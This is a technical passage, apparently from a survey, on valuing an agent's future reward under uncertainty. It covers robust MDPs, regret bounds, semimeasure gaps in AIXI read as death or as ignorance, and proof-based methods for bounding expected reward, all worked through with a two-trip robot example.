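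A defender can also reply that the size of *M* controls the amount of caution. This leads to the next objection, that the answer depends on where the designer draws the boundary. For the robot, only the upper end of the range matters:

| Highest value of *b* in *M* | Plan with the best worst-case value |
|---|---|
| below 0.29 | FAR-FAR |
| from 0.29 to 0.5 | NEAR-FAR |
| above 0.5 | NEAR-NEAR |

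Moving the lower end from 0.1 to 0.01 or to 0.25 changes nothing. If a designer adds *b* = 0.6 to the set as a precaution, the robot's plan changes, however improbable she considers that value. With a prior, she could give 0.6 a tiny weight, and including it would have almost no effect.

Test data give the boundary a firmer basis, as with the interval from 0.08 to 0.12, but the designer still has to choose the confidence level. If she included every value that the data don't strictly contradict, she would be back to the full range from 0.1 to 0.4. She also has to choose how to measure the distance between her estimates and the other distributions in the set, and Grand-Clément lists several common measures. The objection is strongest when there are few data, but a prior also depends most on judgement in that case.

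A different problem arises when the agent reconsiders an earlier plan. The following example simplifies one of Grand-Clément's. A fair coin decides whether an agent enters room A or room B. In room A, it receives 1 with probability 1 − *p*. In room B, it can take or decline a bet that wins ½ with probability *p* and loses ½ otherwise. The agent knows only that *p* is between 0 and 1 and is the same in both rooms.

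If the agent plans in advance to take the bet, its expected reward is

$$\tfrac12(1-p)+\tfrac12\bigl(p-\tfrac12\bigr)=\tfrac14,$$

whatever *p* is. If it plans to decline, its expected reward is ½(1 − *p*), which could be 0. It should therefore plan to take the bet, because the bet does well exactly when room A does badly. But once the agent is in room B, the bet has a worst-case value of −½ and declining is worth 0, so it declines. If it reconsiders in this way, its worst-case value in advance is only 0 instead of ¼.

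The agent could avoid this loss by committing itself to its plan, or the designer could choose the whole policy in advance and have the agent carry it out without recalculating. In room B, however, either approach means taking a bet with an expected loss of up to ½ for the sake of a room that the agent will never enter. A defender of the plan would answer that *p* hasn't changed, and that over many repetitions the plan earns ¼ on average whatever *p* is.

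Another remedy is to make the set rectangular by giving each room its own *p*. Taking the bet then has a worst-case value of −¼ in advance, since room A could pay nothing while the bet loses. The agent declines both in advance and later, so the conflict disappears, but only because the designer has discarded the information that *p* is the same in both rooms. Discarding it makes the agent more cautious. Grand-Clément argues that rectangularity is, in a certain sense, the weakest assumption that ensures one policy is best for every starting distribution.

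Without it, the best policy can depend even on the starting state. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) constructs a problem with two possible starting states in which no policy is best for both, if the agent may consider only its current state.

### Choosing among equal worst cases

The worst-case rule doesn't distinguish between policies with the same worst-case value. If *b* lies between 0.1 and 0.5, NEAR-FAR and NEAR-NEAR both have a worst-case value of 2. But NEAR-FAR earns more for every *b* below 0.5 and the same at 0.5, so there is no reason to choose NEAR-NEAR.

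Abate and colleagues therefore look for policies that are also *best-effort*, which means Pareto optimal over *M*. They prove that every s-rectangular robust MDP has a policy that is best-effort and also has the highest worst-case value, and they give a series of tests for finding one:

1. If only one policy has the highest worst-case value, it is best-effort. Any policy that did at least as well everywhere would have at least as high a worst-case value, so there would be two.
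2. If several policies tie, compare their values under the *best* distribution in the set. If only one has the highest value, it is best-effort.
3. If they still tie, start at the worst distribution and move slightly towards the best one. Under a mild condition on the set, a policy is best-effort if its value rises fastest in every state and also passes a matching test at the best distribution.

In one example, an agent can try to reach a rewarding state with either of two actions. The first succeeds with probability ξ and the second with probability 2ξ, where ξ is between 0 and 0.5. If ξ = 0, the agent never gets a reward, so all policies have a worst-case value of 0. But only the policy that always takes the second action is best-effort.

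Standard software can miss such policies. Abate and colleagues tested PRISM, a widely used program for analysing MDPs, on a grid where an agent sometimes slips while moving towards a goal. Each move came in two versions, one with a fixed probability of slipping and one with a range of probabilities whose upper end was that fixed value. The version with the range is never worse, but when the input listed it after the fixed version, PRISM chose it in only 21% to 23% of the states. Adding the second test raised this to 100% and less than doubled the running time.

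However, the criterion only breaks ties. When *b* is between 0.1 and 0.4, NEAR-FAR is the only plan with the highest worst-case value, so it is best-effort and the robot is as cautious as before.

### A guaranteed minimum and a good average

An owner may want a guarantee for every robot as well as a good average. *Meet Your Expectations With Guarantees* (Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues, 2013) combines these demands in *beyond worst-case synthesis*, the problem of finding a strategy for which every possible outcome meets a fixed threshold and the expected value, under a given probabilistic model, exceeds a higher one.

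Suppose *b* = 0.1 and the owner wants the highest average compatible with her minimum. If every robot must earn at least 1, FAR-FAR and FAR-NEAR are ruled out, and NEAR-FAR is the best remaining plan, with an average of 2.8. If every robot must earn at least 2, only NEAR-NEAR is left, and the average falls by 0.8, to 2.

With more time, the robot can secure its minimum first, then take risks. If it has three hours and must earn at least 1, it should go NEAR once and then FAR twice, for an average of 1 + 3.42 = 4.42. If it must earn at least 2, it should go NEAR twice and then FAR, for an average of 2 + 1.8 = 3.8. A robot still running in the second hour needs to know how much of its minimum it has already earned, so its strategy requires memory.

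Bruyère and colleagues study this problem for long-run averages and for shortest paths, where the aim is to reach a target at low cost. In both cases, they show how to decide whether some finite-memory strategy meets both demands, and how to construct one if it exists. *Expectations or Guarantees?* (2014), an overview of this work, recommends such strategies for controllers that should perform well in everyday conditions and still meet a more modest requirement in very bad, unlikely ones.

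An error in the probabilities changes the expected reward but not the guaranteed minimum. If *b* is really 0.4, robots that go NEAR-FAR average 2.2 instead of 2.8, but each still earns at least 1. The minimum depends only on which outcomes are possible, so it fails if the list of outcomes is incomplete, for example because NEAR trips can also end in a breakdown.

### Regret

Another way to limit caution is to compare each plan with what the robot could have earned if it had known *b*. The difference is the plan's *regret*. FAR-FAR has no regret at *b* = 0.1 and a regret of 2.2 − 1.92 = 0.28 at *b* = 0.4, its maximum over the range. At *b* = 0.1, NEAR-FAR has a regret of 0.62 and NEAR-NEAR has 1.42. FAR-FAR therefore has the lowest maximum regret, although NEAR-FAR has the best worst-case value.

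A plan's regret, unlike its worst-case value, depends on which other plans are available. Suppose *b* is either 0.1 or 0.4, and the robot gains a fifth plan with an expected total of 0 if *b* = 0.1 and 3 if *b* = 0.4. The maximum regret of FAR-FAR rises to 3 − 1.92 = 1.08 and that of NEAR-FAR to 3 − 2.2 = 0.8. NEAR-FAR now has the lowest maximum regret, even though the robot would never choose the fifth plan, which has a maximum regret of 3.42.

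Appel and Kosoy use regret to study learning over many rounds. In their framework, a model assigns each action *a* a set *K*(*a*) of distributions over what the agent may observe. The set contains all its mixtures, and nature may pick a different member in every round, depending on everything that has happened so far. The agent doesn't know which model in a given class is true. Its regret against a true model after *T* rounds is

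$$\mathrm{REG}=\max_{\theta}\Bigl(T\cdot\max_a\min_{\nu\in K(a)}E_\nu[r]\;-\;E_\theta\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Bigr]\Bigr),$$

where θ ranges over all the environments that stay within the model's sets. The agent is therefore compared with the best worst-case value that it could have secured by knowing the model. A comparison with the best policy in hindsight would ask too much. Appel and Kosoy cite an earlier proof that for some robust MDPs, regret measured in that way grows exponentially with the length of an episode.

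The learning method has two parts. An estimator predicts what each action will lead to, and a decision rule then chooses an action that should give either high reward or useful information. The estimator works like a betting market. Each model in the class is a bettor that profits if it is true and the market's predictions fall outside its sets. Another bettor, the pessimist, profits if the market overestimates the reward. The market sets its predictions so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. No bettor can win more than the others have to lose, so the errors it profits from must stay small in total.

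For a suitable ε, the method's regret satisfies

$$\mathrm{REG}\le 2T\,\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon+\alpha+2T\delta,\qquad \varepsilon=\sqrt{\beta/T}.$$

Here β limits the estimator's total inaccuracy, α limits its total overestimate of the reward, and δ is the probability that these limits fail. The *decision-estimation coefficient* dec<sub>ε</sub> measures how much reward an agent may have to lose per round because its observations barely distinguish the remaining models. For a finite class of *N* models, the betting market achieves β ≤ ln(2*N*/δ). With 1,000 models and δ = 0.001, this bound is about 14.5, regardless of the number of rounds. If the coefficient shrinks in proportion to ε, the first term grows like √*T*, so the average regret goes to zero.

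Appel and Kosoy also prove a lower bound. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε, no method can keep the worst regret over the class below a constant times *T<sup>q</sup>* for any *q* < 1. The upper and lower bounds don't match exactly, but together they determine which classes of models an agent can learn at such a rate, provided that a sufficiently accurate estimator exists.

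For robust MDPs that an agent plays in repeated episodes, a newer regret bound grows like √*T*, where *T* is the number of episodes. The best earlier bound grew like *T*<sup>2/3</sup>. After a million episodes, these factors are 1,000 and 10,000, although the bounds also depend on the numbers of states, actions and cycles. The newer bound requires a limit on the total reward per episode, which the earlier one did not.

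Suppose an owner sends out two-hour robots one after another, and each can use the records of all its predecessors. If the true *b* is 0.1, the models "*b* is at most 0.4" and "*b* is at most 0.1" are both true, and the regret bound holds for each. The best worst-case value is 2.2 under the first model and 3.42 under the second, so the robots' average must eventually come close to 3.42. The robots become less cautious as evidence accumulates, and the designer doesn't need to put a prior on *b*.

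The bound applies to episodes that start afresh, so if one robot breaks down, learning continues with the next. It does not cover computing time. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is not efficient, and they leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret that grows like √*T* in this setting.

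## Futures the model leaves unpredicted

In the environments considered so far, the probabilities of the possible responses add up to 1. In some formal environments, they add up to less than 1 after certain histories, and sometimes to 0.

A designer could describe the two-hour robot's environment with a μ that, after a FAR trip, gives probability 0.9 to "still running, reward 2" and has no entry for "broken, reward 0". The other 0.1 is assigned to no response, so someone has to decide what it contributes to the robot's future reward.

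A probability assignment of this kind is a *semimeasure*. For every history *h* and action *a*, it satisfies

$$\sum_e\nu(e\mid h,a)\le 1,\qquad L_\nu(h,a)=1-\sum_e\nu(e\mid h,a).$$

The missing amount *L*<sub>ν</sub> is the *semimeasure loss*. The loss is 0.1 when the robot goes FAR and 0 when it goes NEAR. An ordinary probability distribution has a loss of 0 everywhere.

### Why universal mixtures have gaps

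The robot's designer can add the missing entry, but the gaps in the universal mixture, AIXI's weighted average over all environments that programs describe, cannot be filled this way. Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, explains what causes these gaps in pure prediction. Some programs print a history and then stop, or run forever without printing another symbol. They add to the probability of that history but not to the probability of any continuation.

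Removing these programs would require recognizing them. A program that has printed nothing for a million steps may still print a symbol later, and no algorithm can determine in every case whether it will.

There is also no substitute without gaps that covers the same environments and that a program can calculate to any desired accuracy. If there were one, another program could generate a sequence of bits by always choosing the bit the substitute considers less probable. The substitute's probability for the first *n* bits would shrink roughly like 1/2<sup>*n*</sup>, but the environment that generates the sequence gives them probability 1. The substitute therefore cannot have given that environment any positive weight.

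A program can approximate the universal mixture only from below. Running more programs for longer can raise the estimated probabilities but never lower them, and it never becomes clear how far they still are below the true values. *Solomonoff normalization* divides the probabilities of the possible responses by their sum, so that they add up to one. Hutter notes that the normalized mixture can no longer be approximated from below, although a program can still produce estimates that converge to it.

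### Which rewards still count

Two formulas for the value that agree under a probability measure can give different results under a semimeasure. The alternating formula puts the reward *r*<sub>1</sub> inside the average over the second response. If the probabilities of that response add up to less than 1, the formula also multiplies *r*<sub>1</sub> by the probability that there is a second response.

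For FAR-FAR, the alternating formula now counts only the robots that survive both trips, which gives 0.81 × 4 = 3.24. The Bellman equation adds each reward when it arrives and still gives 0.9 × (2 + 0.9 × 2) = 3.42. The difference of 0.18 is the reward of 2 for surviving the first trip, multiplied by the 0.09 probability of surviving the first trip but not the second.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, give an example where this matters more. One action gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends. The other gives a small reward, say 0.01, and the environment goes on forever without further reward. An agent that uses the alternating formula with an infinite horizon chooses the 0.01, because the formula counts only rewards in infinite histories, and the history with the reward of 1 ends. AIXI's original definition for an infinite horizon had this flaw. Leike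 and Hutter recommend the Bellman form, which counts every reward the agent receives.

### Missing probability as death

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the semimeasure loss as the probability that the agent dies in the current cycle. If no response arrives, the policy has nothing to act on and the interaction ends.

This is provably equivalent to a more familiar model of death. In any environment with gaps, we can add a new response, "dead", with a reward of 0. It gets exactly the missing probability and repeats forever once it has occurred. The new environment is an ordinary probability distribution, and every policy has the same value in it as before, because the added histories contribute only zeros. For the robot, this restores the absorbing state *broken*.

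An agent that plans with a semimeasure therefore acts as if death were worth 0, even though the designer never specified that number. Martin and colleagues prove that if rewards are never negative and some action has a positive value, an agent that knows its environment avoids any action that would certainly kill it at once. They also prove that if all rewards are negative, the agent takes such an action whenever one is available. Moving the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] changes death from the worst possible result to the best.

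### Adding a constant to every reward

If every life lasts two hours, adding the same constant *c* to every reward raises each plan's total by 2*c*, so the ranking of plans stays the same. When life can end early, it raises a plan's expected total by *c* times the expected number of rewards the robot receives, so the ranking can change. That expected number is 1.71 for FAR-FAR, 1.8 for FAR-NEAR, 1.9 for NEAR-FAR and 2 for NEAR-NEAR.

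Suppose the robot can also drive off a cliff, which ends its life immediately. The constant applies to the rewards for successful trips, while death stays at 0:

| Added to each reward | FAR-FAR | NEAR-FAR | FAR-NEAR | NEAR-NEAR | Cliff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **3.42** | 2.80 | 2.70 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 4 | 10.26 | **10.40** | 9.90 | 10.00 | 0 |
| 10 | 20.52 | 21.80 | 20.70 | **22.00** | 0 |
| −3 | −1.71 | −2.90 | −2.70 | −4.00 | **0** |

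A large positive constant makes survival matter more than the difference between NEAR and FAR, so the robot becomes more careful. With a constant of −3, every trip has a negative reward, so the cliff is the best option. Schmidhuber's gasoline robot likewise seeks a long life only because its constant reward is positive.

The designer can prevent this by modelling death as an explicit state and shifting its reward too. A broken robot would then receive *c* for each remaining hour, so every plan would gain 2*c* and the ranking would stay the same.

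Programmers run into the same problem in practice. *DERAIL* (2020), a collection of small test tasks for programs that learn rewards or imitate behaviour, reports that many imitation programs wrongly assign a value of zero to states that end an episode. Depending on the sign of the learned rewards, the agent tends to end its episodes early or prolong them. Two of the tasks test for this. In both, the agent can move between two states until time runs out, or go to a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one task and −1 in the other, so a program biased towards ending episodes early does badly in the first and well in the second.

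The constant is also hard to learn from people's choices. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) examine the common assumption that people comparing two equally long clips of behaviour tend to prefer the one with the higher sum of rewards. A constant raises both sums equally, so the choices contain no information about it. Knox and colleagues prove that when lives can differ in length, even unlimited choices of this kind may not identify a reward function that leads to the right behaviour. They propose instead that people judge how far each clip falls short of the best decisions, and prove that choices made this way do identify such a function.

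### What survivors learn about death

An agent that doesn't know its environment has to estimate the risk of death, and its own experience is misleading. Suppose a trip kills the robot with probability 0.1, and the robot initially gives equal weight to this model and to one in which trips are always safe. After 20 safe trips, the odds of the risky model have fallen to 0.9<sup>20</sup> to 1, or about 0.12 to 1. The robot now estimates the risk of the next trip at about 0.01, although the true risk is still 0.1. The robot's death would be evidence for the risky model, but the robot can't update its estimate after it dies.

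Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimated probability of death approaches zero along the history it experiences, even in a dangerous computable environment. But AIXI need not conclude that it is immortal. If it never jumps off a cliff, its experience cannot weaken its belief that jumping would be fatal. A designer could counteract this bias by giving a robot the records of other robots, including trips that ended in a breakdown.

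Martin and colleagues also tentatively suggest that negative rewards could limit the danger from highly capable agents, because such an agent would destroy itself once it was competent enough, instead of continuing to improve itself. They acknowledge that an agent with this goal would itself be a risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to end its existence is a significant design problem. Their theorems are about idealized agents that no computer can run, so real agents may behave differently.

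### Missing probability as ignorance

A program can stop printing for reasons unrelated to the agent's destruction. In the December 2025 version of *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter write that they know of no strong arguments that semimeasure loss tends to coincide with a chance of death. They propose treating the loss as ignorance about how the history continues. On this view, a program in the mixture is a useful source of predictions and need not describe the world literally. When the program stops printing, the world continues, but the program no longer provides predictions about it.

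The semimeasure then represents a set of ordinary distributions, called its *core*. A distribution belongs to the core if it gives every event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does. The missing probability after a history may go to any of that history's continuations, in any proportions. The core serves as the set *M* in the worst-case rule, so a policy's value is its expected utility under the worst distribution in the core.

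The *Choquet integral* calculates this value without searching through the core. For a utility *u* that is never negative, it is

$$\oint u\,d\nu=\int_0^\infty\nu(u\ge b)\,db .$$

The value is the integral, over all levels *b*, of the probability that the semimeasure guarantees for a utility of at least *b*. A second integral handles negative utilities. Missing probability counts towards a level only if *every* continuation of the history reaches that level.

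If FAR-FAR has a gap of 0.1 after each trip and the possible rewards are 0, 1 and 2, a total of at least 2 has a guaranteed probability of 0.9, because a robot that survives its first trip already has 2. The first-hour gap doesn't count toward this probability, because the robot might earn nothing after it. A total of 4 has a guaranteed probability of 0.81. The probability is 0.9 for levels up to 2 and 0.81 for levels from 2 to 4, so the integral is 2 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.81 = 3.42.

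Each piece of missing probability counts for all utility levels up to the lowest utility among the continuations, so it contributes its size times that lowest utility, as if an opponent had moved it to the worst continuation. No distribution in the core gives a lower expected utility, because all of them assign the missing probability to those continuations.

For other sets of distributions, *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025) proves that the Choquet integral is in general only a lower bound on the worst-case expected value. The integral combines the lowest probability for each reward level, but the distribution that makes a total of at least 2 least likely may not be the one that makes a total of 4 least likely. With a semimeasure, a single distribution gives the lowest probability at every level, because each missing piece of probability can be moved to its worst continuation.

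### The perilous environment

Wyeth and Hutter illustrate the difference between death and ignorance with an environment they call "perilous". Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2 with probability ½, and otherwise the environment does not respond. The rewards in successive cycles have weights ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on.

Always choosing action 1 is worth ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1, and since this policy never meets a gap, its value doesn't depend on how one interprets gaps. Let *V* be the value of always choosing action 2. If the interaction continues, the agent receives 2 with weight ½ and then faces the same situation with all weights halved, which is worth 1 + *V*/2. If a gap means death, the other half of the probability contributes nothing:

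$$V=\tfrac12\Bigl(1+\tfrac{V}{2}\Bigr)\quad\Rightarrow\quad V=\tfrac23 .$$

An agent that interprets gaps as death should therefore always choose action 1.

Now suppose a gap means ignorance. The only rewards in this environment are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation pays 1 in every cycle, including the one in which the prediction failed. That continuation is worth 1, and

$$V=\tfrac12\Bigl(1+\tfrac{V}{2}\Bigr)+\tfrac12\cdot 1\quad\Rightarrow\quad V=\tfrac43 .$$

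(Wyeth and Hutter state only that the value is above ⅔.) The ranking reverses because action 2 can no longer give less reward than action 1, and half the time it gives more.

The result depends on which rewards the designer lists as possible. If the worst continuation gives a reward of *c* per cycle, always choosing action 2 has a value of ⅔ × (1 + *c*), which exceeds 1 only when *c* is above ½. If the designer adds 0 to the list, *c* becomes 0 and the value drops back to ⅔, even though the model never predicts a reward of 0 for either action.

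### When the two interpretations agree

Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral of the discounted reward sum equals the Bellman value when the set of possible rewards is finite, includes 0 and has no negative values. The worst continuation then gives a reward of 0 in every cycle, which is what a dead agent receives. An agent that treats unpredicted futures as death therefore behaves the same as one that assumes the worst about them.

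When rewards are negative, the death and ignorance interpretations can favor different plans. Suppose we subtract 3 from each of the robot's rewards, so that a trip gives −2 or −1. If driving off the cliff means death, it is worth 0 and is the best plan. If it means that the model has no prediction, the worst continuation gives −2 in both hours, so driving off is worth −4 and FAR-FAR, at −2.29, is better. Under the ignorance interpretation, adding a constant to every possible reward cannot change the best plan, because every distribution in the core covers the full two hours.

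When a designer's utility isn't a sum of rewards, the interpretation also determines which histories she has to assign utilities to. If gaps mean death, she needs utilities for finite histories as well as infinite ones. The value is then an ordinary expected utility over both, and it satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. If gaps mean ignorance, she needs utilities only for infinite histories, because an interrupted history gets the utility of its worst continuation.

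The Choquet integral also has a computational advantage. Wyeth and Hutter prove that if the utility is continuous and never negative, and a program can approximate both the utility and the semimeasure from below, then a program can also approximate the value from below, including the value of the best policy. As a program in the mixture runs longer, it may produce a prediction where there was a gap. This moves probability from the worst continuation to a predicted one, so the estimated value can only rise. If gaps are instead treated as death and rewards can be negative, a new prediction that life continues may lower the estimated value, so earlier estimates may have been too high.

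The result has limited practical benefit so far. It doesn't directly improve the existing method for approximating AIXI, because that method needs only estimates that eventually converge, whether from above or below.

### Does ignorance call for pessimism?

Interpreting the missing probability as ignorance determines the set of compatible distributions, but not the rule for choosing among them. In the perilous environment, other rules give other values:

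| Treatment of the missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| count only histories that never end | 1 | 0 |
| death | 1 | ⅔ |
| ignorance, worst continuation (1 per cycle) | 1 | 4/3 |
| ignorance, best continuation (2 per cycle) | 1 | 2 |
| Solomonoff normalization | 1 | 2 |

Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that their interpretation "does not inherently justify pessimism", and suggest that one might look for a philosophically justified normalization instead. But normalization would divide the robot's 0.9 probability of a safe FAR trip by 0.9, making every trip look safe and raising the expected reward of FAR-FAR to 4. If the missing 0.1 stood for real breakdowns, the robot would overestimate its future reward by 0.58.

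In *AIXI with general utility functions*, his note on the paper, Wyeth calls it an early conference paper without complete proofs. He sees the results as one line of evidence that pessimism may be a natural response to ignorance, and says their implications need further study.

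## Proving and computing claims about future reward

Even when a policy's value is well defined, finding it can be hard or impossible. Often nobody needs the exact number. To choose between two policies, it is enough to know which has the higher value, and an agent's owner may only want a bound.

For the two-hour robot, NEAR-FAR is worth 3 − 2*b* and FAR-NEAR is worth 3 − 3*b*. We can't calculate either value without knowing *b*, but NEAR-FAR is better for every *b* above 0.

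Bounds can also show that one plan is better than another. If *b* is between 0.1 and 0.2, FAR-FAR is worth at least 2.88 and NEAR-FAR at most 2.80, so FAR-FAR is better. If *b* can be as high as 0.25, FAR-FAR is only guaranteed to be worth 2.63, and the two ranges overlap. FAR-FAR is still better for every *b* in this range, but to prove it we have to compare the plans at the same *b*. FAR-FAR's value minus NEAR-FAR's is 1 − 4*b* + 2*b*², which is positive for every *b* below 0.29.

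This is why Schmidhuber can say that the target theorem may be easy to prove when both utilities are out of reach.

### Provable lower bounds in AIXI(*t*,*l*)

AIXI chooses the action with the highest value under the universal mixture, but no program can calculate that value. Hutter designed AIXI(*t*,*l*) as a computable substitute. In each cycle, it runs every admitted program of up to *l* bits for up to *t* steps. Each program outputs an action and a number *w<sub>k</sub>*, its claimed future reward. AIXI(*t*,*l*) then takes the action with the highest claim.

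Without further rules, the program that exaggerated most would win. Hutter therefore admits a program *p* only if there is a proof that it never overrates itself:

$$w_k\le V^{p}_{\xi}(h_{<k})\quad\text{for every cycle }k\text{ and every history }h_{<k}.$$

The right side is the value of *p* under the universal mixture ξ. During its set-up phase, AIXI(*t*,*l*) writes out every string of *l<sub>P</sub>* bits, checks whether it is a proof of this condition for some program, and keeps the programs for which it finds a proof. If a program does not answer within *t* steps, its claim for that cycle becomes 0, a valid lower bound because rewards are never negative.

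A program can approximate values under the universal mixture from below, which gives lower bounds on them. It could run the approximation for a fixed number of steps and report the estimate it had reached. This claim is provably valid, and with more steps the claims come as close as desired to the highest possible value.

Hutter proved that AIXI(*t*,*l*) always claims at least as much future reward as any program within the time limit *t* and length limit *l* whose validity has a proof of at most *l<sub>P</sub>* bits. Each cycle takes time proportional to 2<sup>*l*</sup> × *t*, and a length limit of 100 bits allows about 10<sup>30</sup> programs. The set-up time is proportional to *l<sub>P</sub>*² × 2<sup>*l<sub>P</sub>*</sup>, and proofs are typically much longer than the programs they are about. There are about 10<sup>301</sup> strings of 1,000 bits, which is only enough for a proof of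 about 125 characters.

The theorem compares claims, not the rewards the agent later receives. Suppose the two-hour robot works this way, with its known μ in place of the universal mixture. Program A would go FAR twice and claims 3.42 in the first hour, but it can justify a claim of only 0 in the second. Program B always goes NEAR and claims 1 in the second hour. The robot follows A and then switches to B, so it carries out FAR-NEAR, which is worth 2.7. Every claim was valid, because A would have averaged 3.42 if it had stayed in control.

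Hutter acknowledges a related problem, which is that a program may have to continue a strategy that another program started. He compares this to taking over another player's chess game halfway through. He also points out that some programs may act well but need an unreasonably long time to justify their actions with a high claim. AIXI(*t*,*l*) ignores such programs.

### Acting on an unfinished proof

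AIXI(*t*,*l*) and the Gödel machine both give no weight to an unfinished proof. In *Reasoning, Metareasoning, and Mathematical Truth* (1995), Horvitz and Klein instead calculate the probability that a theorem is true while a program is still trying to prove it.

Their program looks for a counterexample, which is an assignment of "true" and "false" that satisfies both the premises and the negation of the conclusion. If there is none, the conclusion follows. The number of paths to check has a known maximum, such as 3<sup>10</sup> = 59,049 for 10 clauses of three terms each, so the program can always calculate what share of them it has covered.

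If the theorem is false, a counterexample may turn up at any point, so a long search without one is evidence that the theorem is true. Let π be the theorem's probability before the search, and let *q* be the probability that a false theorem would have survived the search so far. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{true}\mid\text{no counterexample yet})=\frac{\pi}{\pi+q\,(1-\pi)}.$$

Horvitz and Klein estimated π and *q* by running their program on many randomly generated problems.

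Suppose a robot is trying to prove that a new route is passable. The new route earns 3 if it is passable and 0 if it isn't, and the old route earns 2. If π = 0.5 and *q* = 0.2, the probability that the new route is passable is now 0.83, so its expected reward is 2.5. Finishing the search would let the robot choose correctly in either case, for an average of 0.83 × 3 + 0.17 × 2 = 2.83. This is a gain of 0.33, so the robot should stop searching and take the new route if finishing would reduce its reward by more than that. A robot that waited for certainty would keep searching or take the old route.

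The estimate of *q* comes from earlier problems, so it can be wrong if the new problem is of a different kind. With most proof methods, the robot also can't tell how much of the search is left.

### A logic of expected values

Proving claims about expected reward formally requires a language for stating them. Halpern and Pucella define such a language, a logic of expectation, in *Characterizing and Reasoning about Probabilistic and Non-Probabilistic Expectation*. They give complete axioms for it, so every valid formula has a proof.

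Its formulas compare weighted sums of expected values with fixed numbers. Let *first* stand for "the first FAR trip is safe" and *both* for "both FAR trips are safe". Each counts as 1 if it is true and 0 otherwise. The total reward of FAR-FAR is then 2 × *first* + 2 × *both*. For a single distribution, the axioms allow us to add expected values and multiply them by constants. From *e*(*first*) = 0.9 and *e*(*both*) = 0.81, it follows that

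$$e(2\cdot\textit{first}+2\cdot\textit{both})=2\times0.9+2\times0.81=3.42.$$

The language has no products of expected values, so the figure 0.81 has to be a separate premise.

The logic can also describe sets of distributions. It then uses the highest or lowest expected value across the set, and the value for a sum of payments may no longer equal the sum of their separate values. In the earlier urn example, a bet on black and a bet on white each had a lowest expected payment of 0.1, but someone who holds both bets is certain to receive 1. The axioms for sets therefore replace the equation for sums with an inequality.

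For a single distribution, a logic that mentions only probabilities can express everything that this one can. For sets, Halpern and Pucella prove that the logic of expectation is strictly more expressive. The following two sets show why. Each contains three distributions over a total reward of 0, 1 or 2:

| | Probabilities of 0, 1 and 2 | Expected rewards | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), (0.3, 0.2, 0.5) | 0.7, 1.1, 1.2 | 0.7 |
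| Set B | (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | 0.8, 0.9, 1.3 | 0.8 |

In both sets, the probability of each total ranges from 0.2 to 0.5, and the probability of each pair of totals ranges from 0.5 to 0.8. A and B therefore have the same highest and lowest probabilities, but their worst-case expected rewards differ. Reasoning about worst-case future reward therefore requires formulas about expectation.

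Halpern and Pucella show that, even with this extra expressiveness, deciding whether a set of formulas can be true together is NP-complete, as it is for ordinary propositional logic. But the logic has no notion of time or action, so describing a long life would take a separate statement for each relevant combination of events.

### Calculating backwards through a program

The *weakest pre-expectation calculus* handles sequences of actions by following a program's structure. It extends Edsger Dijkstra's method for proving programs correct. In the early 1980s, Dexter Kozen laid the groundwork for reasoning about probabilistic programs, and Annabelle McIver and Carroll Morgan later added choices whose probabilities are unknown.

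The calculation starts with a quantity *f* that we care about at the end, such as the total reward. It then works backwards and finds the expected value of *f* as a function of the variables before each instruction:

| Instruction | Expected value of *f* before it |
|---|---|
| set *x* to *E* | *f* with *E* in place of *x* |
| first *C*, then *D* | apply the rules to *D*, then apply them to *C* using the result |
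| *C* with probability *p*, otherwise *D* | *p* × (result for *C*) + (1 − *p*) × (result for *D*) |
| if *B* then *C*, else *D* | the result for *C* where *B* holds, and the result for *D* elsewhere |

FAR-FAR is a short program with two variables, *total* and *alive*:

```
total := 0; alive := 1
FAR
if alive = 1 then FAR
```

Here `FAR` adds 2 to *total* with probability 0.9 and otherwise sets *alive* to 0. The quantity of interest at the end is *total*, and the calculation has four steps:

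1. Before the second trip, the expected final total is 0.9 × (*total* + 2) + 0.1 × *total* = *total* + 1.8.
2. The robot makes this trip only if it is alive. Before the "if", the expected final total is therefore *total* + 1.8 × *alive*.
3. The first trip either adds 2 to *total* or sets *alive* to 0. Before it, the expected final total is 0.9 × (*total* + 2 + 1.8 × *alive*) + 0.1 × *total* = *total* + 1.8 + 1.62 × *alive*.
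4. At the start, *total* is 0 and *alive* is 1, which gives 1.8 + 1.62 = 3.42.

For this program the result is the same as the Bellman equation's, but each step is also a line in a formal proof. The proof can use bounds instead of exact values. If we know in step 2 only that a surviving robot can expect at least 1.5 more reward, then FAR-FAR is worth at least 0.9 × (2 + 1.5) = 3.15. This proves that FAR-FAR beats NEAR-FAR, which is worth 2.8.

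The version with unknown probabilities takes a minimum instead of an average. If *b* may be 0.1 or 0.4 on each trip, step 2 gives *total* + 1.2 × *alive*, and the worst-case value of the whole program is 0.6 × (2 + 1.2) = 1.92.

A loop has no last instruction to start from, so one guesses a formula and checks it against one round of the loop. If the robot keeps going FAR until it breaks down, a suitable guess is *total* + 18 × *alive*. While the robot is alive, a round gives 0.9 × (*total* + 2 + 18) + 0.1 × *total* = *total* + 18, which matches the guess. This proves that the robot can expect at most 18.

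The same check doesn't prove that the robot can expect at least 18, although that is true. Consider a robot that waits forever and never earns anything. The guess "5 if alive" also passes the check, because after one round of waiting the robot is still alive and the formula still gives 5. The 5 always refers to reward from later rounds, which the robot never receives. Proving a lower bound for a loop therefore requires an additional argument that rules out such guesses, for example that the loop ends with probability 1 and that the quantities involved are bounded.

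### Model checkers

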